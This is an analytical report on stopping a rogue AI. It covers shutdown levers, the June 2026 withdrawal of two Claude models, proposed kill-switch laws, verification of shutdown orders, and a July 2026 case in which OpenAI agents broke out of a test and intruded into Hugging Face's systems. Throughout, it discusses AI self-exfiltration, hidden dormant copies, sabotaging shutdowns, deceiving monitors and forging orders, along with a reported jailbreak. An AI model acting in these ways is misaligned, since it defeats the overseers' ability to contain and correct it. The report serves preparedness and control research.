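# Which actions needed to stop a rogue AI depend on payments, identity and administrative systems

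## The levers, and what it means for one to depend on administrative systems

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and users and against their intentions. Researchers and lawmakers more often say "loss of control", and they disagree about what the phrase covers. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared published definitions and found no consensus on how capable the AI would have to be, or on whether people could ever get control back.

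If it happened, people would have a short list of actions to try. Each is a lever, an action by which they could stop or contain the AI, and the levers sit in different hands:

- The developer withdraws the model, so that customers and other programs can no longer reach it. Two models went offline in the United States in June 2026 after a government directive.
- The operator of a data centre shuts down the machines on which the AI runs.
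- An electricity company disconnects the data centre from the grid.
- Network companies cut the connections of a building, a region or a country (Vermeer, at the US research organisation RAND, has studied a shutdown of the whole internet).
- Police enter the premises, seize equipment and arrest anyone who is helping the AI.
- Armed forces occupy or destroy the site.

All of these involve organisations that rely on administrative systems, the civilian systems that move money, prove who people are, and hold the records on which officials and firms act. If those systems failed while an AI was loose, some levers might stop working and others might work as before for days or weeks. People have used few of the levers against an AI, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary outages, cyberattacks, government orders and exercises.

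Even when every bank and login works, someone has to know where the AI is running. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, warn that tracing a rogue AI to particular hardware could be very difficult or effectively impossible, especially if it has spread to home computers. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which maps the places where someone can halt a running AI system, finds that no legal instrument in force covers the servers, the computing hardware or the power supply. An electrician ordered to cut the power to an AI would have no rule written for that case to check the order against. Cutting the power may also corrupt the logs that investigators need, and it does not undo what the AI has already done elsewhere.

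### What the levers act on

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to survive and operate: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production facilities, and power generation and distribution. An AI operating worldwide would need all five, though one holding out in a single region might manage with fewer.

He divides the response into two steps. Containment stops the AI from operating freely or spreading, but the AI may survive it. Neutralisation removes the threat, and has to come before anyone lifts the restrictions, because otherwise the AI can resume where it left off. For example, an AI that had left dormant copies of itself on consumer devices might restart once the networks came back. A data centre may therefore have to stay switched off and guarded long after the initial shutdown.

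Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents into three classes by how much infrastructure the response has to disrupt. Class 0 incidents require measures at a single facility at most, and the developer can often end them alone. In Class 1, authorities shut down computing clusters or cloud regions, disrupt networks or disable robots. Class 2 requires an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power, over a wide area. He expects the damage to medical, food and water supplies to affect billions of people, and he would let only the highest political authority order such a shutdown, after very confident verification.

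Dependence on administrative systems probably rises with the class. The manager of one data centre can act on a phone call from a known colleague, but a Class 1 order has to reach many firms, and each has to believe it. Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover how to verify an incident, though he suggests that infrastructure operators may need standing instructions for when nobody can reach them. For accidental incidents, where no AI is working against the response, he proposes automatic circuit breakers that disconnect if their own mechanism fails. They would not need a working bank or login when triggered. He thinks they are mostly unsuitable for Class 2, where a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

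### Two opposed expectations

Suppose banks, login services and government offices hand much of their routine work to AI systems, many of them copies of the same few models. The same fault could then appear in all of these places on the same day, and so could a shared tendency to defect, meaning to act against the people who deployed the systems. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have enough access, permissions and capability that only a trigger is missing, such as misalignment (the AI pursues goals its developers did not intend) or a malfunction. They think society will probably reach this state unless it deliberately manages the spread of AI into high-stakes work.

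Even a short disruption could do harm. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable AI has escaped control but still runs on machines that people can identify. Once it has copies elsewhere, the easy levers are gone. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. If officials cannot confirm who is giving orders and engineers cannot get through a locked door, a single morning's delay might use up the whole window.

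Identity systems also affect what a rogue AI can do. Barnett and colleagues want cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work platforms to verify their customers' identities strictly, so that a rogue AI cannot easily rent computers or hire people. If those checks fail open, letting customers through unchecked, the failure that slows the response also makes it easier for the AI to spread.

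*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) extends the argument to government, arguing that an AI that froze communications or transport could keep a cabinet or a company board from meeting. Its real-world example is much smaller. In December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment behind Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. This is good evidence that an AI agent can break a commercial system by accident, but weak evidence that one could stop a government from making decisions.

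The counterargument is that someone who controls the breaker, the cable or the gun needs none of these systems. A person can open a circuit breaker whether or not they were paid this month. Barnett and colleagues, who are otherwise pessimistic about emergency shutdown, call it "relatively technically straightforward" to shut down AI systems that are confined to data centres. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also accepts that switching a machine off is a practical safeguard in many settings, provided that people identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard.

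Both expectations can be true of the same lever. The technician at the breaker needs no payment system to open it, but still has to be told which breaker to open, believe the order, get into the room, and return to work over the following days. The disagreement is about those other steps and how long they would take without the usual systems.

### Payments, identity and records

Payments systems carry instructions to move money from one account to another. In the United States, wages mostly travel through the automated clearing house network, in which an operator sends a file to a bank and the bank credits its customers. In November 2023 one operator, The Clearing House, sent some files with names and account numbers masked, so the banks could not tell whose money it was. CBS News' *Some bank customers still can't get their paychecks as direct-deposit woes persist* describes workers who were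 still waiting on Tuesday for pay that had failed to arrive the previous Friday.

Identity systems check that people are who they claim to be and are allowed to do what they are asking to do. Hotel guests use one when they sign in to book a room, and on 17 November 2026 Marriott guests had trouble doing so because of a technical fault. Staff badges and network engineers' logins also rely on identity systems.

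Records systems hold the facts that officials look up before they act, such as who owns a building or who is entitled to a benefit. On 12 November 2026, when Microsoft's email and office services failed, social services staff in Orange County, California, could not check whether visitors qualified for benefits or what they already received. New University's *Microsoft 365 outage halted social services in Orange County* (2026) reports that people had to fill in applications by hand, which caused a backlog at one regional centre. The agency was handling visits and calls normally again the next day.

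The Marriott and Orange County failures happened during an unusually bad week for outages. IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages* reports that Microsoft's services went down on Thursday 12 November and came back by Saturday. On Friday, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded departing flights across the United States for more than four hours. On Monday 16 November, a software bug at the bank JPMorgan Chase delayed transactions, including some with other banks' customers, until about 6:30 p.m., and United Airlines had a separate failure. Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, had failures on Tuesday.

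The official explanations differ widely. Microsoft blamed a software defect that coincided with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity. The FAA's outage came from a router that a contractor had installed while replacing old cables, and Apple's came from an internal update. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack, according to *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. A security specialist interviewed in TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) pointed out that many services depend on a few cloud, identity and payment platforms, so people notice at once when one fails, but that the timing of outages alone does not establish a common cause.

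The organisations may have been under a shared pressure, because AI tools now find software flaws in very large numbers and the people who run these systems are hurrying to fix them. Microsoft's security release for November 2026 addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 in the same month of 2025, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to a software patch. It is a guess that patching also caused the other organisations' outages. If it did, administrative systems can fail within a short time of each other without an attacker or a defecting AI.

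The week's failures were much less severe than the worst case, in which payment, identity and records systems all fail completely across a whole country during an emergency. Nobody has seen that happen. Microsoft's email was back before Chase's payments slowed down. The longest of these failures lasted about two days, and people who lost a computer system could still use cash, paper and the telephone.

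### How to test a lever

A small incident from that week shows why dependence is hard to spot from outside. The jail in Arapahoe County, Colorado, could not release prisoners whose families had paid their bond online. It checked online payments through notifications sent to Outlook, Microsoft's email program, which was down (NDTV, *Amid Microsoft Outage, US Jail Unable To Release Prisoners*, 2026). Families could still pay in person at the jail. The payment system and the cell doors both worked, so an auditor who checked only those would have missed the problem. It therefore helps to break a lever into stages and examine each one separately.

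The first of the five stages is deciding to act. Officials or managers have to learn of the danger, confer and agree. This may take a while even in normal conditions, because Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) called for response plans and regular drills, and RAND has since rehearsed part of this stage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A real council would need secure communications or a room that everyone can reach. The network that the NSA lost on 17 November was one it uses for classified information.

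The recipient must then verify the order by confirming that it is genuine and that the sender has the authority to give it, which normally means checking a login, a signature or a directory. Transmitting the order is a separate stage, because even a genuine order is useless in a mailbox that nobody can open. KSL's *Microsoft outage shows the risks of relying on a single technology provider* reports that when British police could not receive crime reports online during the outage, they asked people to telephone with urgent ones. The telephone served as out-of-band communication, a channel that does not run over the network that has failed.

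Carrying out the order means getting to the right equipment and switching it off, disconnecting it or seizing it. The last stage is keeping this up for as long as containment is needed. Payments are most likely to matter at this stage, because guards and engineers have to keep coming to work and will eventually expect wages.

The same three questions apply to every stage: which administrative system it needs, how long it keeps working after that system fails (its endurance), and how much delay the manual fallback adds once the endurance runs out. A manual fallback is a slower way of doing the same thing without the failed system, such as a metal key, a paper form or a voice call. If there is no fallback, the lever stops working until someone repairs the system.

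The time needed to stop the AI is then a simple sum over the first four stages:

T = (t₁ + d₁) + (t₂ + d₂) + (t₃ + d₃) + (t₄ + d₄)

Each t is the time a stage takes on a normal day, and each d is the delay its fallback adds. A d is zero if the stage does not need the failed system or finishes before its endurance runs out. The fifth stage needs a comparison instead of a sum, because the action holds if people can keep it up for as long as containment has to last.

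Take a data-centre shutdown that normally needs six hours. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Stage | Everything working | Payments down for three days | Door system down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to act | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Verifying the order | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Transmitting it | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Carrying it out | 2 hours | 2 hours | 6 hours |
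| Time until the machines are off | 6 hours | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Keeping them off | Holds | Holds, if staff will work unpaid for three weeks | Holds |

The payments failure makes no difference, because no step in the first six hours requires a payment and three days without wages is well under the three weeks that the staff will tolerate. The failed door system adds four hours while someone finds a locksmith, even if it is working again that evening. The length of an outage is therefore a poor guide to how much it harms a lever.

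Whether the four-hour delay matters depends on the AI. If it needed eight hours to copy itself to machines elsewhere, a six-hour shutdown would stop it in time and a ten-hour one would not. A metal key in the guard's desk might cut the delay to ten minutes. If neutralising the AI took five weeks and payments stayed down throughout, the staff would lose patience in the third week, and the lever that had seemed unaffected by a payments failure would fail.

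The sum also assumes that the fallbacks do not depend on one another. A company may plan to use the telephone to verify an order, transmit it, and call a locksmith if the door will not open. That gives it a fallback at three stages, but one failure of the telephone network would remove all three.

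## How the US took two AI models offline in June 2026, and the shutdown powers proposed since

The clearest test so far of a developer's ability to shut off its models came on Friday 12 June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two of its Claude models from every customer. Officials were worried about what people could do with the models. Neither model had gone rogue, so the case gives no evidence about an AI that resists a shutdown. It does show how long each stage took on a day when telephones, logins and government offices were all working.

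### Friday 12 June by the clock

Anthropic had released the models that Tuesday. Both used the same underlying model, but Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that do defensive cybersecurity work. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes much of what followed, based largely on unnamed officials and company sources. All times are US Eastern.

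- Friday morning: officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, without success.
- 1 p.m.: the government telephones and gives the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". According to the company's side, the caller gives no details.
- 5:21 p.m.: a letter from the Commerce Department arrives. It bars every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States.
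- 9:59 p.m.: Simon Willison, a software developer, loses access to Fable.

The last time is unusually exact because Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable a short message about once a minute. The script got a normal reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message at 9:59. Other customers may have lost access a little earlier or later, though Axios also reports that access ended at about 10 p.m.

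The government never set out its reasons in full. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Nolan (2026) writes that the administration was reportedly also worried about unauthorised Chinese access. One official told Axios that Mythos had reached a new level of danger that no other company's model had reached.

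Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor software flaws that were already known. It later tested the claim that Fable had special abilities, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to what the report described.

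Deciding took most of a day, from Amazon's call to the letter, and was the slowest of the first four stages. It might have taken longer if more departments had been involved. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). Transmitting the letter took one message. Verifying it took no reported time, because the company had been arguing with the government all day and knew something was coming.

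Carrying out the order took at most 4 hours and 38 minutes. The engineering may have taken much less time, because Anthropic's managers kept talking to the administration after they heard that the export rules were coming. Fable then stayed offline for 19 days. Keeping the models offline was easy, because a withdrawn model stays offline unless the company switches it back on.

No step in the shutdown required a payment or a search of government records. The company's engineers would have needed their own logins, and both sides needed a telephone. This suggests that a developer could withdraw a model during a banking failure about as fast as on any other day. A telephone failure would have disrupted the shutdown more, because the calls that day had also made the company more likely to believe the letter.

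### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic cut off Americans even though the letter did not order it to, because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time and the order took effect at once.

Blocking users by location would not have satisfied the order, because the export rules count as foreign anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order barred access for a French engineer on a temporary visa in Seattle but allowed it for an American on holiday in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To block only the people the order covered, the company would have needed something like a passport check on the person behind each request, for a product that it says hundreds of millions of people could use.

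Many of those people never log in to Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that businesses build the models into sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows, which send requests on behalf of whoever is using them. Anthropic can see which company's account a request came from, but not whether the employee who caused it is Canadian.

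Two kinds of shutdown were possible that evening. Cutting off every user required a letter and a company willing to obey it, while cutting off only some users required an identity system that did not exist. The lack of that system widened the shutdown instead of preventing it. This is the better way to fail when containing a rogue AI, because a developer that is unsure whom to cut off cuts off everyone.

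But the shutdown also cut off organisations that were using Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. In a real emergency, a shutdown might cut off people defending a hospital or a power company against the AI.

The way the government restored access suggests a simpler alternative to passport checks. On 26 June it approved Mythos for a set of US organisations, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as a release to specific trusted partners. Checking a short list of organisations is far easier than checking the nationality of millions of people, and a developer could write the list before an emergency and keep a copy on paper. The government lifted the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter that, by Anthropic's figures, blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99%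 of the time.

### What made the letter binding

Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable on Friday morning and had let the 90-minute deadline pass. It complied only after the letter added a legal threat. The letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Since no licence existed yet, the requirement was in effect an order to stop.

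Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department fairly regularly uses these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never sent one this broad. House members soon wrote to ask about it, and the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) calls it a significant new use of export powers.

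It is doubtful that the power stretches that far. The rules count giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export to that person's home country only if the company "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and reads the answer has received no technology. The user never sees the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and, together with its design, make up the working model. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

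The government could reply that foreign laboratories can train a copy of a model on its answers if they ask it enough questions. Harvard Law Review calls this argument weak because the rules don't treat handing over a finished program as this kind of export either, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program. It also notes that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, not foreigners in general. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later.

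None of these doubts slowed the shutdown, because Anthropic obeyed first and argued afterwards. OpenAI did much the same that month when it delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest but without a binding order. Large American companies with a lot to lose have so far done what the government wanted within days. A firm that insisted on a court ruling before acting could have taken much longer.

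The larger limit is that a letter can stop only the copies a company controls. Fable's users sent their questions to machines running the model on Anthropic's behalf, so when those machines stopped answering, every user lost access. If a rogue AI had copied its weights to servers rented under a false name, those copies would have kept running even if Anthropic had switched off its whole service, and there would have been nobody to order or fine. The same limit applies to models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. To stop such copies, people would have to find the machines and use another method, such as cutting off their power or network connection.

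Even the official copies of a model may be hosted on other companies' platforms. Customers could also reach Fable through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to confirm that no provider was still passing requests to the suspended models. A developer that orders a shutdown may therefore also have to message each cloud provider, and each provider has to believe the message.

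### What existing law provides

The government used an export rule partly because it had no law for stopping an AI. *The Law of Stop*, by law professor Oren Perez, surveys forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and finds binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may run again. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but rarely specifies who should press it and when.

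Perez also studied how often people stop AI systems that are doing harm. He had two language models from different laboratories independently classify some 1,400 incidents under rules he had fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents left after exclusions, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the models also classified what had been missing. This was mostly legal authority or an institution able to act for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves.

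The 80% figure does not measure the chance that a shutdown would fail. A collection of harmful incidents leaves out cases where someone stopped the system before it did harm, so it probably makes stops look rarer than they are. The judgement about what was missing is even less reliable, because it concerns something that did not happen, and two language models trained on similar text may make the same mistake about it. Setting the rules beforehand does at least prevent a researcher from adjusting the categories to suit the result. The finding about agents is more useful here, because it suggests that new legal powers alone would not stop the kind of system most likely to go rogue.

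Legal authority and working equipment may not be enough either. Perez describes an accident at Davis station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. People passed him for more than 20 minutes. A marked stop button was beside him. Anyone was allowed to press it, without logging in or verifying an order, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived, and the man died ten days later.

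### The powers proposed since

Lawmakers in Britain and the United States have proposed several ways to fill the gap. None was law by late November 2026.

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NC12 (UK) | The Secretary of State | Proposed in the Commons; a revised version was on the Lords' list of amendments on 14 August |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House on 23 July; still before Congress in November |
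| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | The developer itself | One senator blocked a fast-track vote on 16 September |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | The Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in the House in July; sponsors updated it in November |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | The federal government | Three House members released an outline on 19 November |
| California's recommendations | The state | Published 18 November; the governor-elect plans to work on them with the legislature from January |

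The British proposal deals most practically with how ministers would deliver a shutdown order. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put it forward as an amendment to a cyber security bill, with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey, provide secure communication channels for the minister's use, and hold regular exercises to check that they could receive an order safely and carry it out. If an operator broke these rules, officials could close the premises and turn the systems off themselves.

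The Commons had not considered NC12 by 3 June. When the bill reached the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, took up the idea. His version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), also covers companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale, wherever their machines are. That closes a gap, because a data-centre operator may not know which of its customers' programs is the AI in question. His version also adds prison terms of up to two years. Both versions apply only if the AI has helped to compromise a computer network or system and the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, so a minister who only suspected that an AI was preparing to escape might not have grounds to act.

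The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make developers carry out the shutdown. The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from selling access to them. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model from answering, cut off users and shut it down. Homeland Security could order them to do so after an AI had sabotaged a shutdown, hidden its actions from a monitor, pursued a goal its developer never intended, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended behaviour. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

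The bill excludes what happens during structured testing, which might have led to a dispute over whether the bill covered the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, when AI agents broke out of a test. Like the June letter, an order under the bill would not reach copies the company does not host.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers to build a kill switch but let them, rather than the government, decide when to use it. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection defeats, and Senator Rand Paul objected. News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Paul's worry that the requirement was so open-ended that doctors might need a kill switch in software for checking prescriptions. Because developers would have no outside order to verify, this proposal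 is the least exposed to a failure of identity systems, though it also depends most on the developer being willing to stop. Anthropic's refusal on the morning of 12 June shows that a company and a government can look at the same report and disagree about whether there is an emergency.

The remaining American proposals give less detail about how a stop would work. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). California's recommendations include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that neither California nor the SAFE AI Act's sponsors have said what evidence would count as an emergency, so officials would have to work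 it out under pressure. That would prolong the decision, which was already the slowest stage in June.

*Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about all of these measures, arguing that AI systems are becoming so good at deception that shutdown rules may not work on them. An AI that can deceive its monitors might also be able to impersonate a minister.

### Knowing that an order is genuine

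Suppose the night manager of a data centre receives a message in the Secretary of State's name, telling her to switch off four halls of machines. She has probably never spoken to the Secretary of State, and she has to decide quickly whether to obey. If the order is forged, obeying it may cut off a hospital's software or the systems people are using to fight the AI, but if it is real, ignoring it leaves the AI running.

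A later message telling her to switch everything back on is at least as dangerous. A rogue AI that failed to prevent a shutdown could still try to end it early, and by then the staff would be tired and the customers would be angry. Any check on orders to stop should therefore also apply to orders to resume.

Normally she could rely on a digital signature. The department signs the order with a secret key, and her computer checks the signature against the department's public key. The check works without a network if the computer already holds the public key. But she would need a connection to find out whether the department had cancelled the key that morning after someone stole it. She may also be unable to open the message if she cannot log in.

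Nobody needed any of this in June, because Anthropic could connect the letter to a day of telephone calls. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) also notes that a US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent it. A data-centre operator hearing from a minister for the first time would have no earlier contact to check the order against. The department also does not publish its "is informed" letters, so a third company asked to help could not compare the letter with a public copy.

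The simplest manual fallback is a call-back, in which the manager hangs up and rings the department on a number she already had, ideally from a printed list. This matters more now that software can imitate a familiar voice, because she relies on the number she dialled rather than on how the person sounds. A call-back takes minutes if someone answers. It fails if the telephone network is down, the list is out of date, or the duty officer has gone home.

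Pre-shared codes work over any channel, including a radio or a stranger's mobile phone. The department and the data centre each keep the same list of codes in a sealed envelope, and the sender reads out the next one. Each code works only once, so a forger who overhears it can't reuse it. Someone has to deliver the envelopes in advance, replace them when staff leave, and keep the codes off any computer that the AI might read. The operator also needs to know in advance which offices may use the codes, because a correct code shows that the caller has the list but doesn't prove that they have the legal power to give the order.

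If nothing electronic can be trusted, the department can send a courier with a signed paper order. That could take an hour across a city or most of a day across a country, and a government with hundreds of sites would need hundreds of couriers. The courier also has to prove who he is. An official pass is little help if the manager has never seen a real one or can't reach the office that could confirm it. It would be better if the two had met during a drill, or if the courier carried a code that matches one in the manager's safe.

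If only one minister can give an order, that minister may be asleep or cut off when it is needed. Authorizing more people makes it more likely that someone can act, but also gives a forger more people to impersonate. In an invented example, each official has a 50% chance of being reachable during an outage, and there is a 1% chance that a forger has obtained any given official's codes. With *n* officials, any one of whom can act alone, the chance that at least one is reachable is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, and the chance that a forger can pose as at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

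| Who can give the order | Chance that a real order is possible | Chance that a forged one is possible |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 50% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 87.5% | 3% |
| Any one of ten | 99.9% | 9.6% |
| Any two of ten, together | 98.9% | 0.4% |

Requiring any two of ten officials to agree does better in both columns than letting any one of three act alone. A larger group is therefore not a weakness in itself, as long as nobody in it can act alone. The arithmetic assumes that the officials' problems are unrelated, which they would not be if all ten used the same telephone network or kept their codes in one database.

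The American proposals would add people who can give orders, without any such rule. If several of them passed, a developer in San Francisco might have to recognise orders from Homeland Security, the Commerce Department and the state of California, each with its own staff and letterhead. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the company to confirm that it has carried out an order and lets officials inspect the result, but gives it no procedure for checking that the order is real. The voluntary standards the bill also calls for could supply one. The secure channels and regular exercises in the British text come closer to solving the problem, especially if some exercises are held with the usual email and logins switched off.

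### Misuse and hijacking

A government could misuse the power to shut down an AI, and the June case has already raised this worry. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the administration was singling the company out. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the letter amounted to a licensing regime, and that companies would no longer dare to cross the White House. An enemy state, or the rogue AI itself, might also take over the shutdown system and use it to turn off everyone else's machines.

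Supporters of a shutdown law have a good answer to concerns about misuse. The government stopped two models without such a law, and a statute would add limits. Anthropic made this argument on the day it complied. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wanted the law to set out a fair and transparent process. Under NC12, the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and if officials stepped in to close a site, its operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company ask Homeland Security to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the company would have to obey in the meantime.

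Courts are much less use against hijacking, because a forged order could do its damage in minutes. Requiring a person to carry out the order is better protection. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the bill gives Homeland Security no direct access to developers' servers, so someone who broke into the department's systems would still have to persuade the company's staff. This makes a stop slower, partly because the company can ask questions first. Anthropic did so for most of a day, which is a long delay if the AI really is escaping.

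The legal safeguards also depend on administrative systems. The AI Kill Switch Act treats a company's request as refused if Homeland Security does not answer within five days. If an outage stopped the department from working, a shutdown order would therefore stay in force. This would help containment, but a company that had received a mistaken order would have to stay offline until the department recovered or the appeals court could hear its case.

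## How operators stop their own machines, from Facebook in 2021 to Hugging Face in 2026

A company can stop its own machines without a minister's order, so it doesn't have to check whether such an order is genuine. It can use a software stop, in which engineers type commands from wherever they are, or a physical stop, in which somebody goes to the building and opens a circuit breaker or pulls out a cable.

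A software stop usually combines several measures. Engineers revoke credentials, the passwords, keys and digital tokens that a program uses to prove it may enter a system. They end jobs by telling the software that manages a group of computers to terminate particular programs. They may also isolate a server, blocking its connections but leaving it switched on so investigators can examine it. Engineers can do all this in minutes without disturbing other customers, but they first have to log in through the operator's own identity system.

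If the identity system fails, engineers cannot log in, but an AI that logged in earlier may keep running until its credentials expire. One manual fallback is an emergency account that bypasses the normal login service, with its password kept in a safe. A software stop also works only if the machines carry it out, and an AI that had gained administrator privileges might be able to reverse it.

Nobody has to log in to a server to cut its power, so a physical stop works even on machines that no longer respond to commands. It is less selective, because one breaker may feed equipment belonging to hundreds of customers. An Arizona Daily Star article quotes RAND's Michael Vermeer as saying that stopping an AI in one building could be "trivially easy", perhaps a matter of pulling a plug. But cutting the power at a burning data centre in Strasbourg in 2021 took at least an hour and a half.

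### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. AI agents were active inside part of its systems from Thursday 9 July to Monday 13 July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). *The Law of Stop* puts their number at about 700.

Hugging Face noticed the agents itself. Its monitoring software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff then revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. The company still did not know whose agents they were when it published this account on 16 July.

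OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether it was affected too. On Monday 20 July it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that the agents were its own, four days after the disclosure and a week after the activity at Hugging Face ended. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes these dates from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face had stopped the agents on its own systems before the two companies' teams connected.

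Hugging Face did not need an official order, a payment or the intruder's name to respond, since a revoked credential stops working for whoever holds it. A company could do the same while banks and government offices were closed, as long as its staff could still log in. Hugging Face's staff could log in, so the case does not show how the response would have gone without a working identity system.

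The stop also came late. The agents took about 17,600 actions over those days, which included a weekend, though most of the actions failed. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response. Staff can revoke a credential quickly once they know which one to revoke. But an AI that needed only a few hours to copy itself elsewhere would have finished long before Monday.

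Hugging Face could act only on its own machines. The agents kept attacking OpenAI's systems until 19 July, six days after they had lost access to Hugging Face's, and OpenAI began revoking credentials there. OpenAI also had to contact the owners of four other services where the agents had used accounts. By 28 July it had deactivated the unreleased model that took part. If Hugging Face had known on 13 July whose agents they were, it could have telephoned OpenAI and perhaps saved most of a week. A defender can protect itself without knowing where an attack comes from, but nobody can shut down the source until someone has found it.

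### The British advice of August 2026

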